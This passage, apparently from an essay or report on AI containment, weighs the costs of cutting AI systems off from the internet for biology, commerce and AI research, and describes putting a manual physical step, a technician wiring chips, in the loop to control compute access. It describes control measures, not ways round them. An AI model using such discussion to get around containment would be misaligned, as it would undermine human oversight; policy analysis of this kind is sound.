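Disconnection would slow other fields more than AI research. Advances in biology may have to wait for real-world experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that new technologies may also have to wait for specialized materials and for regulators. An isolated system could still analyze saved genetic data and propose drugs, but it could not order samples, arrange a trial or follow patients.

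A developer could avoid part of this loss by building a laboratory inside the isolated site and letting the system control its instruments over a local network. Experiments there would take as long as they do anywhere else. But the site could not include the suppliers, hospitals and patients that later stages of the work need.

Commerce would lose the most, because most of the work requires live access and a shop cannot bring its customers inside an isolated site. An AI system that sets prices needs to know what people are buying today and what competitors charge. If staff brought in sales figures once a day, the system could learn from only 365 rounds of prices a year, while a connected system could try several a day. The isolated system also could not take orders or answer complaints.

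If a rule cut off internet access for AI products as well as for models in training, it might slow AI progress considerably, mainly by making it harder to pay for computing power. Developers would lose much of the customer income that partly pays for their chips, and much of what they learn from how customers use their products.

Because purely digital work avoids most of the delays of physical research, Luuk favors designing systems that "put physics in the loop". For AI research, the physical step would have to be artificial. For example, a technician might have to connect a group of chips by hand before each large training run. That would slow the research even if the system had a perfect copy of the web, because the technician would control its access to computing power.
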